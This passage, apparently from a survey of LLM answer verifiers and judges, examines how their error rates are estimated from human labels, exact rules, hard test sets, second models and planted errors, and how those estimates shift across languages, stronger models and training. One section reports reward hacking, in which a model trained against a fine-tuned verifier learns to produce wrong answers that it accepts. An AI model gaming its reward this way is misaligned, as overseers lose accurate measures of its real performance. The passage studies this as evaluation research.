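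The annotators agreed with the judge on 95.8% of their individual decisions and with each other on 93.7%. Lee, Shin and colleagues conclude that the judge is as consistent with people as people are with each other. This would be a good sign if the annotators had worked blind, but both started from the judge's verdict. The same pattern can arise if they accept most verdicts and object to different ones. For example, two people who each object to 4.2% of verdicts at random will agree with the judge 95.8% of the time but with each other only 92% of the time. The 300 verdicts therefore show that people seldom objected to the judge, but not how often they would have reached the same verdict themselves.

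Another way to raise agreement is to label blind but then revisit only the disagreements. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, did this for a judge that decided whether models had invented code for impossible programming requests. They labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, re-examined every disagreement against the response and the grading rules, and then measured agreement, which was 94% with a kappa of 0.91. They don't report the agreement before re-examination.

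Re-examining only the answers on which people and the LLM judge disagree can turn a mismatch into a match, but never the reverse. It can still improve the estimate of the judge's errors. Suppose that in 1,000 answers, people mislabel 30 and the judge misjudges 30, with five answers in common. The first comparison shows 50 disagreements. If the re-examination corrects all 25 of the human mistakes it covers, 25 disagreements remain. That count misses the five shared mistakes, but it is closer than 50 to the judge's true total of 30. The estimate gets worse if the people re-examining the answers tend to defer to the judge.

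Dasu and colleagues also labelled 30 responses blind for the stage at which a programmer's tools would catch the invention. They matched the judge on 29 and describe no re-examination there. The two results aren't comparable, because the questions differ, but this one is easier to interpret.

Researchers can also drop ambiguous items, as *Hippo* did with six of its 200 records of website agents. Counting all six as errors would raise the judge's error rate from 5.7% to 8.5%. Dropping such items is reasonable when they have no right answer, but the 20,000 will still include similar ones unless the researchers remove those too.

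Dropping questions can also change a benchmark score substantially. After the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues excluded the 86 faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which left 116, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some increase was inevitable, because the reviewers had looked for faults only among questions the model had failed. If every answer the grader originally accepted was on the remaining questions, dropping the other questions would by itself raise the score to 82%. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different questions, and point out that the model often had a correct solution to the excluded ones.

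### When people and judges disagree about a proof

A disagreement between a verifier and a human judge doesn't show which is wrong. Grayzel studied this for mathematical proofs, which require a judgement about the reasoning as well as the final answer. The study used 1,000 attempted proofs of Olympiad problems, each graded by an expert from 0 to 7. Three inexpensive language models also graded each proof, with a reference solution in view. A grade of 6 or more counted as a pass, and the combined verdict was a pass only if all three models passed the proof.

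This verdict disagreed with the expert's on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. The models passed 45 that the expert had failed and failed 76 that the expert had passed. Grayzel then had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of these without seeing any of the earlier grades:

| Type of disagreement | Regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the models | GPT-5.5 sided with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models pass, expert fails | 25 of 45 | 10 | 15 |
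| Models fail, expert passes | 15 of 76 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 40 of 121 | 18 (45%) | 22 (55%) |

Grayzel warns against reading the 18 cases as human errors, because another model's disagreement with an expert doesn't make the expert's grade doubtful. Grayzel concludes only that the disagreements are "not mostly clear-cut judge mistakes". Weighted by how common each type of disagreement is, the 18 cases would represent about 48% of the 121 disagreements. If they were all human errors, correcting them would cut the disagreement rate from 12.1% to about 6%.

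The caution seems right. With 40 proofs, the 95% interval for the 45% figure runs from about 31% to 60%. GPT-5.5 also used the same prompt as the three models and may share some of their tendencies. Its explanations often depended on one technical point, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The answer is partly a matter of what the competition allows, and an expert grader may be more reliable on that than a model.

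The grading scale caused some of the disagreements. The prompt allowed only grades of 0, 1, 6 and 7, while the experts used the whole range. Of the 45 proofs that only the models passed, 32 had an expert grade of 4 or 5. The models had no grade between 1, a fail, and 6, a pass, for a proof that was mostly right but incomplete. Even when GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert that one of these proofs failed, it always gave a 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the expert's grade.

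GPT-5.5 did not regrade any of the 879 proofs on which the models and the expert agreed, so mistakes they shared would have gone unnoticed.

### Is it enough to agree as well as another person would?

If people disagree with each other, it seems unreasonable to expect a verifier to agree with them perfectly. The realistic alternative is usually another human grader, who would also disagree with the others on some answers. If the verifier agrees with the other graders at least as well as that person would, and is much cheaper, researchers seem to lose nothing by using it.

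Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this argument into a statistical test. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. For each item, compare how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
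3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the higher cost of human labels.
4. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues' test is a higher standard than a bare agreement figure because it shows whether 90% agreement is good or poor for the task. It also accounts for sampling error. They applied it to six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets, and at least one combination of model and method passed on nine of the datasets.

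*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the model's and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a set margin. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed, or 95 with the best prompt for each model, so the test does reject many combinations.

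Both tests are designed for tasks without an independent standard of correctness. Calderon and colleagues assume that true labels are unavailable and use the other annotators as a substitute. Omar and colleagues contrast their setting with checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. If the task is to judge how helpful a reply is, human opinion largely defines the right label, and the argument is strong, but most answers that a verifier grades are right or wrong regardless of what people think.

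For such answers, equal agreement can hide errors that all go in one direction. In this invented example, 80% of the answers are correct, and everyone's mistakes are independent:

| | One human grader | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances, share of all answers | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong rejections, share of all answers | 2% | 0% |
| Agreement with another human grader | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| Score given to the model | 80% | 84% |

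The verifier agrees with human graders slightly more than the graders agree with each other. With three graders, 100 answers and a margin of ten percentage points, it would almost always pass the alternative annotator test. But it accepts one in five incorrect answers, which inflates the score by four points, whereas the human graders' errors cancel out.

Adding more human graders would help, but running the verifier more times might not. A majority vote of three such graders would be wrong on only 0.7% of answers, because they seldom make the same mistake. A verifier that is lenient towards a certain kind of answer will probably be lenient on every run. The verifier in *LongDS-Bench* tended to be lenient.

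Careless labelling also helps the verifier when human agreement is the benchmark, because the more the human graders disagree with each other, the easier they are to match. In Omar and colleagues' test, the permitted loss of agreement grows in proportion to human disagreement. This makes sense for subjective tasks but is hard to justify when the disagreement comes from haste.

Measuring agreement between people shows how much a perfect result can mean. If a human grader mislabels 4% of answers, a flawless verifier will match all 50 of that person's blind labels only 13% of the time. When a verifier matches all 50 labels on answers that people find hard to grade, the sample may have been unusually easy, or the annotators may have seen the verifier's verdicts or revisited their disagreements.

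## Checks against exact rules, hard test sets and other models

People can label only a small part of what a verifier grades, but researchers can check many more verdicts in three ways. They can compare the verdicts with the results of exact rules on answers simple enough for the rules to grade correctly, run the verifier on a public test set that people have already labelled, or have a second model grade the same answers.

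### Exact rules on integer answers

A short program can judge some answers as well as a person can, such as when the reference answer is 35 and the response ends with 35 in a box. *KCSAT-ML* used such cases to check its verifier, OpenAI's GPT-5. Of the 339 exam questions in its main set, 227 have integer answers. Models gave 95,072 responses to these questions, and a program could extract a final answer from 70,431 of them (74.1%). The program and the verifier agreed on 99.31% of those. In 351 of the 483 disagreements, the verifier accepted an answer that the program rejected, and in the other 132 it did the reverse.

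Most of the disagreements seem to be errors by the program. The program and the verifier disagreed on only 20 of the 44,982 responses (0.04%) in which the model had put its final answer in a box or written only the answer. They disagreed on 463 of the other 25,449 (1.8%), where the final answer was harder to identify and the program took a number from the last line or from a phrase that looked like an answer. Typically, the program had picked up an intermediate number from a long derivation, while the verifier had read the stated answer.

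Bad extraction would also explain why the verifier looks lenient. A wrongly extracted number will seldom equal the reference answer, so the program will reject a correct response that the verifier accepts. The 132 cases where the verifier was stricter than the program fit this explanation less well, because the program did find the reference number in them. The verifier may have wrongly rejected some of those responses.

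*KCSAT-ML* compares models with and without extended reasoning, so a verifier that erred more on one kind of response could distort the comparison. Agreement was 99.58% without reasoning and 99.05% with it, but for unmistakable answers it was about 99.95% in both cases. The gap comes from the longer responses, where the verifier has to guess more often.

The check leaves out the 112 questions whose answers are fractions, expressions, decimals or options, for which exact rules are less reliable. It also leaves out the quarter of responses to integer questions from which the program couldn't extract an answer. If every question received the same number of responses, the rules tested about half of the verifier's verdicts, and probably the easier half. A verifier that was nearly perfect on that half and wrong on 5% of the rest would be wrong about 2.5% of the time overall, but the check would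 still show 99% agreement.

The 70,431 responses also come from only 227 questions, about 310 each. If the verifier's errors depend on the question, the number of questions matters more than the number of responses. If a verifier mishandled 1% of integer questions, there would be a 10% chance that a sample of 227 included none of them.

### Test sets with human labels

Several research groups have published collections of questions, reference answers, model responses and human labels that anyone can use to test a verifier. Two of these collections have the same name.

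To build *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 22 models answer 8,000 questions from 41 sources. A language model provisionally labelled the responses, and for each question the researchers picked two it had accepted and two it had rejected. At least two people then labelled each of these responses, and another annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The questions are divided equally by answer type into numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text.

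The harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, began with about 1.45 million generated responses, which five language models judged. Only responses on which the models split three to two were kept, and people labelled 2,000 of these. Removing unsuitable items left 1,000 responses, of which 291 were correct and 709 incorrect.

The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, taken from university courses and academic competitions. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered them all, with responses averaging about 4,500 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed the labels. The reported agreement between annotators was 0.88 to 0.92, so even specialists found some of these answers hard to judge.

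VerifierBench, from Liu and colleagues, began with over 1.3 million responses from 53 models. Three small language models judged them, and the researchers discarded every response on which the three agreed. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the rest several times with different prompts. Responses on which its verdicts agreed went into a pool of training data. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute, and 2,817 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates and questions without a clear answer.

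The annotators also recorded the reasons for their labels, which produced a list of more than 30 patterns behind verifier errors. For example, a response that starts with a wrong answer and then corrects itself counts as correct. A response that picks the right option letter but adds the text of a different option counts as incorrect, and so does an interval that wrongly includes its endpoint.

Chen and colleagues built the VAR dataset to train and test their own verifier, xVerify. It has responses from 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, with different prompts, and people then labelled every response in the two test portions. In the training portion, people checked only the harder mathematics problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels differed. The researchers also created items by rewriting answers in equivalent forms, such as changing option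 letters to numerals.

### From ordinary to contested answers

The next table shows the accuracy of several verifiers on the two sets from Yan and colleagues. The last row, added for comparison, shows the accuracy of rejecting every answer.

| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
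| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| math-verify (exact rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |

All the language models do worse on the hard set. GPT-4o loses about 20 points and scores barely higher than a verifier that rejects every answer would, while CompassVerifier, which Liu and colleagues trained on contested cases, loses fewer than 5. Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges whose disagreements defined the hard set, so some of its drop results from how the set was chosen. The exact rules instead do better on the hard set, probably because they reject many answers and most answers in the set are incorrect.

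The ranking of the verifiers also differs between test sets. Qwen3-32B is three points ahead of CompassVerifier-32B on VerifyBench but 16 points behind on VerifyBench-Hard. On VerifierBench, where Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict without any reasoning first, Qwen3-32B scored 70.7%, GPT-4.1 81.1% and CompassVerifier-32B 90.8%. CompassVerifier's training data came from the same pipeline as VerifierBench, which probably gives it an advantage, but its result on VerifyBench-Hard suggests that much of the improvement is real.

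These sets also show which kinds of answers are hard to verify. On VerifyBench, GPT-4o judged 95% of matrices correctly but only 78% of equations. It judged 87% of answers with several numbers correctly; models often reject a correct list of numbers because its order differs from the reference. Yan and colleagues also found that verifiers reject unsimplified expressions that are equivalent to the reference. The opposite mistake, described earlier, is to accept an unsimplified expression when the question asks for a simplified one. Prompting a verifier to be more lenient about form may therefore reduce the first mistake but increase the second.

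A verifier with high overall accuracy can still have a serious weakness in one subject. On the expert-level VerifyBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of xVerify judged 90% of responses correctly. It accepted 96.5% of the correct chemistry answers but only 55.8% of the correct mathematics answers, so it would cut a model's mathematics score almost in half. Qwen3-14B, a general model, had about the same overall accuracy when it could reason at length, but it accepted 80% of the correct mathematics answers.

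The smallest version of xVerify has results on all of these test sets, so it shows how much a measured error rate depends on the choice of answers:

| Test set | Answers in the set | Accuracy of xVerify-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| VAR test set | Same benchmarks and models as the training data | 96.9% |
| VAR generalization set | Seven other benchmarks, four additional models | 95.5% |
| Expert-level VerifyBench | University and competition questions | 88.8% |
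| VerifyBench | One correct and one incorrect response per question | 82.5% |
| VerifierBench | Answers on which verifiers disagreed | 79.8% |
| VerifyBench-Hard | Three-to-two splits between five verifiers | 78.1% |

The same verifier has an error rate of 3% on one set and 22% on another. Chen and colleagues designed the generalization set to test xVerify on unfamiliar material, and xVerify's accuracy fell by only about one point. The set used new benchmarks and new models, but its prompts, labelling rules and way of choosing answers were the same as in the training data. Accuracy fell further on other groups' sets, which suggests that new benchmarks and models alone didn't make the material unfamiliar enough.

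### Why a hard set can't give the ordinary error rate

If a test set contains only answers that a group of verifiers disagreed on, the verifiers' average accuracy on that set is limited. When five verifiers split three to two on an answer, at most three of them are right, so their average accuracy on a set of such answers can't exceed 60%. This limit applies however accurate the verifiers are overall, even if they split this way on only one answer in 10,000.

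The five judges used to select VerifyBench-Hard averaged 91% on VerifyBench and 60.6% on the hard set. The selection method would have capped their average on the hard set at 60% if their verdicts had stayed the same, so some must have changed between selection and testing. The 30-point drop therefore reflects the selection method and is almost no guide to their error rate on ordinary answers. Verifiers not used in the selection have no such cap, but they may also do poorly on the same answers.

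To get from a hard set to an overall error rate, researchers would need two more numbers:

overall error rate = w × (error rate on contested answers) + (1 − w) × (error rate on the rest)

where w is the share of contested answers. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's answers are contested and a verifier errs on 12% of them, about the rate for gpt-oss-120b on VerifyBench-Hard. Those errors affect only 0.24% of all answers. If the verifier never errs on the other 98%, its overall error rate is 0.24%, but if it errs on 3% of them, the rate is 3.2%. The hard set can't distinguish these two cases because it leaves out the uncontested answers.

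Some hard test sets leave out the responses on which verifiers agree, because the researchers assume that verifiers are right when they agree. Liu and colleagues describe the responses on which their three small models agreed as trivial, and people never labelled them. If all three models wrongly accepted the same kind of answer, the researchers would have discarded those answers at the first step.

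Even the ordinary VerifyBench doesn't directly give an error rate for a benchmark, because half of its responses are correct and a benchmark may have a different share. The 4.15% error rate of gpt-oss-120b is the average of its rates on correct and incorrect responses, so the two rates add up to 8.3%. In the running example, 80% of the answers are correct. If those answers were otherwise like VerifyBench's, the overall error rate would be 1.7% if all the errors were wrong acceptances and 6.6% if they were all wrong rejections.

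Test sets are more useful for ruling verifiers out. A verifier that accepts only 56% of one model's correct mathematics answers is a poor choice for a mathematics benchmark, even if it matched 50 human labels on other material.

### Agreement with a second model

A second model can grade all 20,000 answers in the running example for far less than human judges would charge. Some researchers therefore use agreement between models as evidence that the first model is reliable.

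*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compares AI systems that review code and report defects. A language model judged whether each reported defect was real. It had no answer key, so it was not a verifier in the usual sense. A second model rejudged 40 of the items and agreed with the first on all of them. Kwon puts the upper limit on their disagreement rate at about 7% and warns that this is far too coarse to support the error rates of around 0.5% that the study was trying to measure.

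The sample was also one-sided, since the first model had accepted at least 32 of the 40 items as real. Kwon considers the scorer's rejections essentially unverified and doesn't count the result as verification at all, because two models can make the same mistake.

The effect of shared mistakes is easy to calculate. Suppose two graders each have an error rate e, and the second repeats a share s of the first one's errors. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at the rate

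disagreement rate = 2e(1 − s)

After 50 matches out of 50, the upper limit on this disagreement rate is 5.8%. The corresponding limit on the error rate depends on s:

| Errors of the verifier that the second model repeats | Chance of 50 matches if both err on 5% of answers | Upper limit on the error rate after 50 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Only by coincidence | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 61% | 29% |
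| All | 100% | None |

If the two models' errors are independent, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement with a perfect human judge, because either model's errors would show up as disagreements. If the second model repeats 90% of the first model's errors, the same 50 matches are compatible with an error rate of 29%. Grading all 20,000 answers with both models would measure the disagreement rate very precisely, but it wouldn't reveal s, the share of errors the second model repeats. To estimate s, researchers need answers whose correctness they know from another source.

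### Fourteen judges with the same weakness

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. People labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Labelling five of the six took about 200 hours. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback without a reference answer, since many different comments on a program can be valid.

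Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still agree with people on about 91% of all the feedback, slightly less than a judge that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

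Combining the judges helped little. A majority vote of all fourteen rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues raised this to only 30.9% by rejecting any item that at least four judges rejected.

These two figures also show that the judges' errors were not independent. If they had been, a 31% success rate for the four-judge veto would mean that each judge rejects about 20% of invalid items. A majority would then reject only about 1% of them, far below the actual 19.2%. The majority vote counts missing verdicts as rejections, but even if a tenth of all verdicts were missing, the expected figure would be only about 6%. Probably most judges could easily detect some of the invalid feedback, but nearly all of them missed much of the rest. For feedback that nearly all judges miss, another judge would mostly add another wrong acceptance.

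The exact rates won't carry over to answer verifiers, because judging feedback on code is much harder than comparing a short answer with a reference. In the VerifyBench test, removing the reference answer from the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 95.8% to 78.9%. But verifiers with a reference may also tend to err in the same direction. People labelled most of the contested answers for VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard as incorrect, and both groups of researchers suspect that language models accept answers too readily. However, many of the responses came from fairly weak models and may have been mostly incorrect to begin with, which weakens this evidence.

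### Planted errors

Researchers can check a scorer without relying on another judge by creating items they know to be wrong. Kwon mixed 206 invented defects into the scorer's material, and the scorer rejected all of them. As Kwon acknowledges, this is weak evidence of how the scorer handles harder cases, because many of the invented defects referred to things that did not exist in the code.

For a harder test, Kwon took 24 defect reports that the scorer had accepted and made 12 of them false by changing one detail in each, such as a location or a number. Kwon left the other 12 unchanged. The scorer rejected all 12 altered reports, accepted 11 of the unaltered ones and abstained on the last. Kwon had predicted that it would reject only 40% to 75% of the altered reports.

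With 12 items, the upper limit on the share of missed errors is still 22%. Six of the altered reports described the code as correct, so the scorer could have rejected them from their wording alone. For the other six, the limit is 39%. The 11 acceptances are weaker evidence than the rejections because the scorer itself had originally judged those reports to be real, so accepting them again shows only that it repeats its verdicts.

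The same method would work for an answer verifier that compares answers with a reference. If a response correctly ends in 1/2, a program can change the ending to 1/3, and the verifier should then reject it. This can produce thousands of incorrect answers, which are the least common kind in random samples. However, these are errors that the researchers thought of, and a model's own wrong answers may be harder to recognise.

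## Verifier errors when answers, languages or uses change

The 5.8% limit in the running example applies only to the 20,000 answers that the sample came from. If the researchers later use the same verifier for a new model, for questions in another language or as a training reward, the limit carries over only if the verifier errs about as often on the new answers.

### A different mix of answers, or different error rates

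A new set of answers can have a different share of correct ones, or the verifier can misjudge correct or incorrect answers more often than before. The table uses the earlier verifier, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 90%, and shows what happens if a new model is less accurate, if specificity falls to 70%, or both. The last column applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the original error rates.

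| Model's true accuracy | Specificity | Wrong verdicts | Reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (original answers) | 90% | 3.6% | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 90% | 6.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 7.6% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 61.4% |

The correction still gives the true accuracy if only the share of correct answers changes, but not if the verifier's specificity changes. A rise in the score from 80.4% to 84.4% could mean a better model or a more lenient verifier. Researchers can't tell which from the verdicts alone, so they need human labels on the new answers.

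The overall limit of 5.8% doesn't apply if the share of correct answers changes, even if nothing else does. After the perfect sample, the verifier could still be accepting 25.9% of incorrect answers. These errors would make up 5.2% of all answers when a fifth are incorrect, but 13% when half are. The separate limits for correct and incorrect answers still apply if the new answers of each kind are similar to the old ones.

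Incorrect answers from different models often aren't similar. A verifier's specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects, is an average over many kinds of mistake, such as arithmetic slips, wrong units and misread questions. If a new model makes fewer slips and misreads more questions, specificity can change even though the verifier rejects each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

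### Other languages and benchmarks

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on three benchmarks in six languages. The study separately varied the language of the question and the language requested for the answer. An LLM judge, M-Prometheus-14B, was given a reference answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as correct.

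The five authors checked the judge on a random sample spread evenly over benchmarks, models and languages. They rated the responses without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings matched the judge's on 80.3% of 935 responses, with a kappa of 0.60.

The models often didn't respond in the requested language. Agreement was 81.5% on responses in the requested language, 74.3% on responses in another language and 70.2% on responses that mixed languages. The prompt told the judge not to penalise the wrong language, so following the prompt doesn't explain the lower agreement. Only about 150 responses were in another language and about 90 were mixed, so the 7-point drop for responses in another language could be due to chance.

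The choice of benchmark made a larger difference:

| Benchmark | Agreement with reviewers | Judge's acceptance rate compared with reviewers' |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 89.8% | 7.7 points lower |
| LSQA (questions about particular cultures) | 81.6% | 5.7 points lower |
| MMMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 69.3% | 28.1 points higher |

On MMMLU, the judge accepted 66.0% of responses and the reviewers accepted 37.9%. The judge's specificity was 0.526, so it accepted almost half of the incorrect responses. The reported figures imply that it wrongly accepted about 90 responses, and in 55 of these the model had chosen the wrong option. Most of the others probably had the correct option but a faulty justification, which the reviewers counted as incorrect, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as correct.

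Over all three benchmarks, the judge's acceptance rate was only about 5 points too high, because its strictness on two benchmarks offset much of its leniency on the third. Most of the problem was therefore not visible in the pooled result. The judge's errors would also have changed the study's conclusions. On MMMLU, models did 3.8 points better on English questions than on Hindi ones by the judge's verdicts, but 19.8 points better when Yeom and colleagues scored by exact option match. They consider 19.8 points an upper bound on the effect of language, because some of the Hindi questions had faulty translations.

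The judge's bias also varied by language within a benchmark. On LSQA, it accepted as many responses as the reviewers did when the requested language was English, but its acceptance rate was 14 points lower than theirs when the language was Hindi. These figures are rough because each language had about 50 responses, but a check on English alone would have found no bias.

A new benchmark also has new reference answers. In one check described in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A verifier that makes few errors on numerical answers may therefore reject many correct answers on a benchmark whose references list only some of the acceptable ones.

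### Altered medical statements

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa with human annotators of 0.78 on medical concepts but 0.24 on concepts that researchers had altered. The original study supports a weaker conclusion than that the judge works well on ordinary material and fails on subtle errors.

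In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model played patients with specified medical histories, and the judge checked whether it stated their medical facts accurately. Nearly all the statements were accurate, so the team replaced 292 concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "hypertension" with "prehypertension", to give the judge and the annotators errors to find.

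| Cohen's kappa | Judge and human labels | Two human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,786 concepts, including the altered ones | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| The 292 altered concepts | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The review describes 0.78 as the result for unaltered concepts, but that figure covers the full set. The review also omits that kappa between the two human annotators fell almost as far, from 0.73 to 0.30. The study therefore doesn't show that the judge handles subtle changes worse than people do.

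Part of the fall in kappa comes from the mix of labels. The reported figures imply that the judge and the human labels agreed on about 78% of the altered concepts. Most of these concepts were inaccurate by design, so chance alone would produce about 72% agreement. With an even split between accurate and inaccurate statements, the same 78% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56. The altered concepts were harder to judge, but the difference is smaller than the two kappas suggest.

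### Stronger answering models

A validation sample drawn from one model's answers may not show how well a verifier judges a stronger model's answers. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no reference answer whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and then judge solutions from all 15. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the weaker model's failures on easier problems don't distort it. Most of the verifiers showed the same pattern in mathematics, knowledge and logic. They also accepted most correct solutions, and slightly more when the answering model was stronger.

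Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while strong models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A second language model checked solutions for visible slips and found fewer in those by stronger models.

The effect can cancel out the benefit of fewer wrong answers. Suppose the weaker model gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one gets 20. At these rates, the verifier would accept 16 of the weaker model's wrong answers and about 17 of the stronger model's.

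A verifier with a reference answer is probably much less prone to this. If the reference is 12 and a response concludes 7, the two don't match, however convincing the argument for 7. Language models seem to rely heavily on the reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five leading models were given a deliberately false solution while grading answers to physics questions. Their marks were much less accurate than when they had no solution, and they gave almost no credit to some correct answers because these differed from the false solution.

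A reference answer doesn't make every verifier reliable, though. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compares judges on 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. With the reference answer, Claude Opus accepted 0.1% of incorrect answers, but Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% and Qwen3-8B 17.0%. These figures don't show whether a verifier gets worse as answering models improve. Gupta and Joshi call this decline a hypothesis for verifiers with a reference, because the main evidence for it is from verifiers without one.

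Stronger models can also cause more wrong rejections, even when the verifier has a reference answer. Huang and colleagues found that one widely used set of exact rules accepted on average only 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, a lower share than for weaker models. They explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. An LLM verifier may also have more trouble with these answers than with the ones in its validation sample.

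### Verifiers as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a verifier grades a model's answers, and training makes the accepted kinds of answer more likely. Answers that the verifier wrongly accepts can therefore become more common. An upper limit on the verifier's error rate measured before training covers only the answers the model was giving at that time.

Huang and colleagues tested whether a verifier that is more accurate on fixed answers also works better as a reward. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to verify mathematics answers. Fine-tuning raised its sensitivity from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on a fixed set of answers that exact rules had not accepted.

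They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with different rewards. When the reward included a language model, exact rules graded each answer first, and the language model rechecked only the answers the rules had rejected. At intervals during training, GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 of the training questions as an independent check.

| Reward | Best average benchmark score | Reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
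|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | 55.0% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the original small model | 57.3% | Stayed close |
| Rules and the fine-tuned small model | 55.6% | Diverged after about 450 training steps |

The fine-tuned verifier was better than the original at judging fixed answers but worse as a reward for training. When it was used as the reward, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's grades eventually fell steeply and the trained model's benchmark scores collapsed.

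Accuracy on the fixed answers didn't predict which verifier would remain reliable, though it isn't harmful in itself. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify was even more accurate on the fixed set, with a sensitivity of 78% and a precision of 90%. When it served as part of the reward, the gap between the reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed below 0.4 percentage points throughout.

GPT-4o has the same limitation when used as a check. It agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 answers, with a kappa of 0.93, but those answers were also a fixed set, so the result doesn't establish how well GPT-4o grades answers from late in training.

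Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's initial error rate matters less than whether the trained model can learn to reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, but learning can stop or reverse when the model can reproduce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

Verifier errors are less of a problem when grading a finished benchmark. The model has already given its answers, so the verdicts can't influence them, and the upper limit on the error rate from a random sample still holds.

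If developers repeatedly use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model, they may pick a version partly because the verifier wrongly accepts more of its answers. This effect should be much weaker than in training, because choosing among ten versions uses far less feedback than rewarding every answer. The developers can check for it by labelling a fresh sample of the chosen version's answers.

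### Changes to the verifier itself

A validation sample tests one combination of model, prompt and settings. The verifier's error rates can change, even on the same answers, if a company updates the model behind an unchanged name, or if a researcher rewords the prompt or changes a setting halfway through a project.

Yeom and colleagues asked a model whether its own answers were correct, without showing it a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the language of the instruction. On average, the model's ability to tell correct from incorrect answers hardly changed, but individual judgements could reverse. The model assigned one correct French answer a confidence of 1.00 when the instruction was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

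The prompt template had a much larger effect in one model, Qwen3-8B. Switching to a template meant for extended reasoning, while still reading off the verdict immediately, lowered AUROC from 0.86 to 0.57. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, and 0.5 is chance. This was an unusual way to use the template, but a similar mismatch could easily go unnoticed in a grading program.

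Exact rules are also sensitive to settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that gave four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers the same reference answers, rewritten but mathematically identical to the originals. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

The human labels remain valid when only the verifier changes, because they describe the answers. In the running example, the researchers can run the new version of the verifier on the same 50 answers. If it matches all 50 labels, the 5.8% limit also applies to it, provided nobody used those labels to adjust it.

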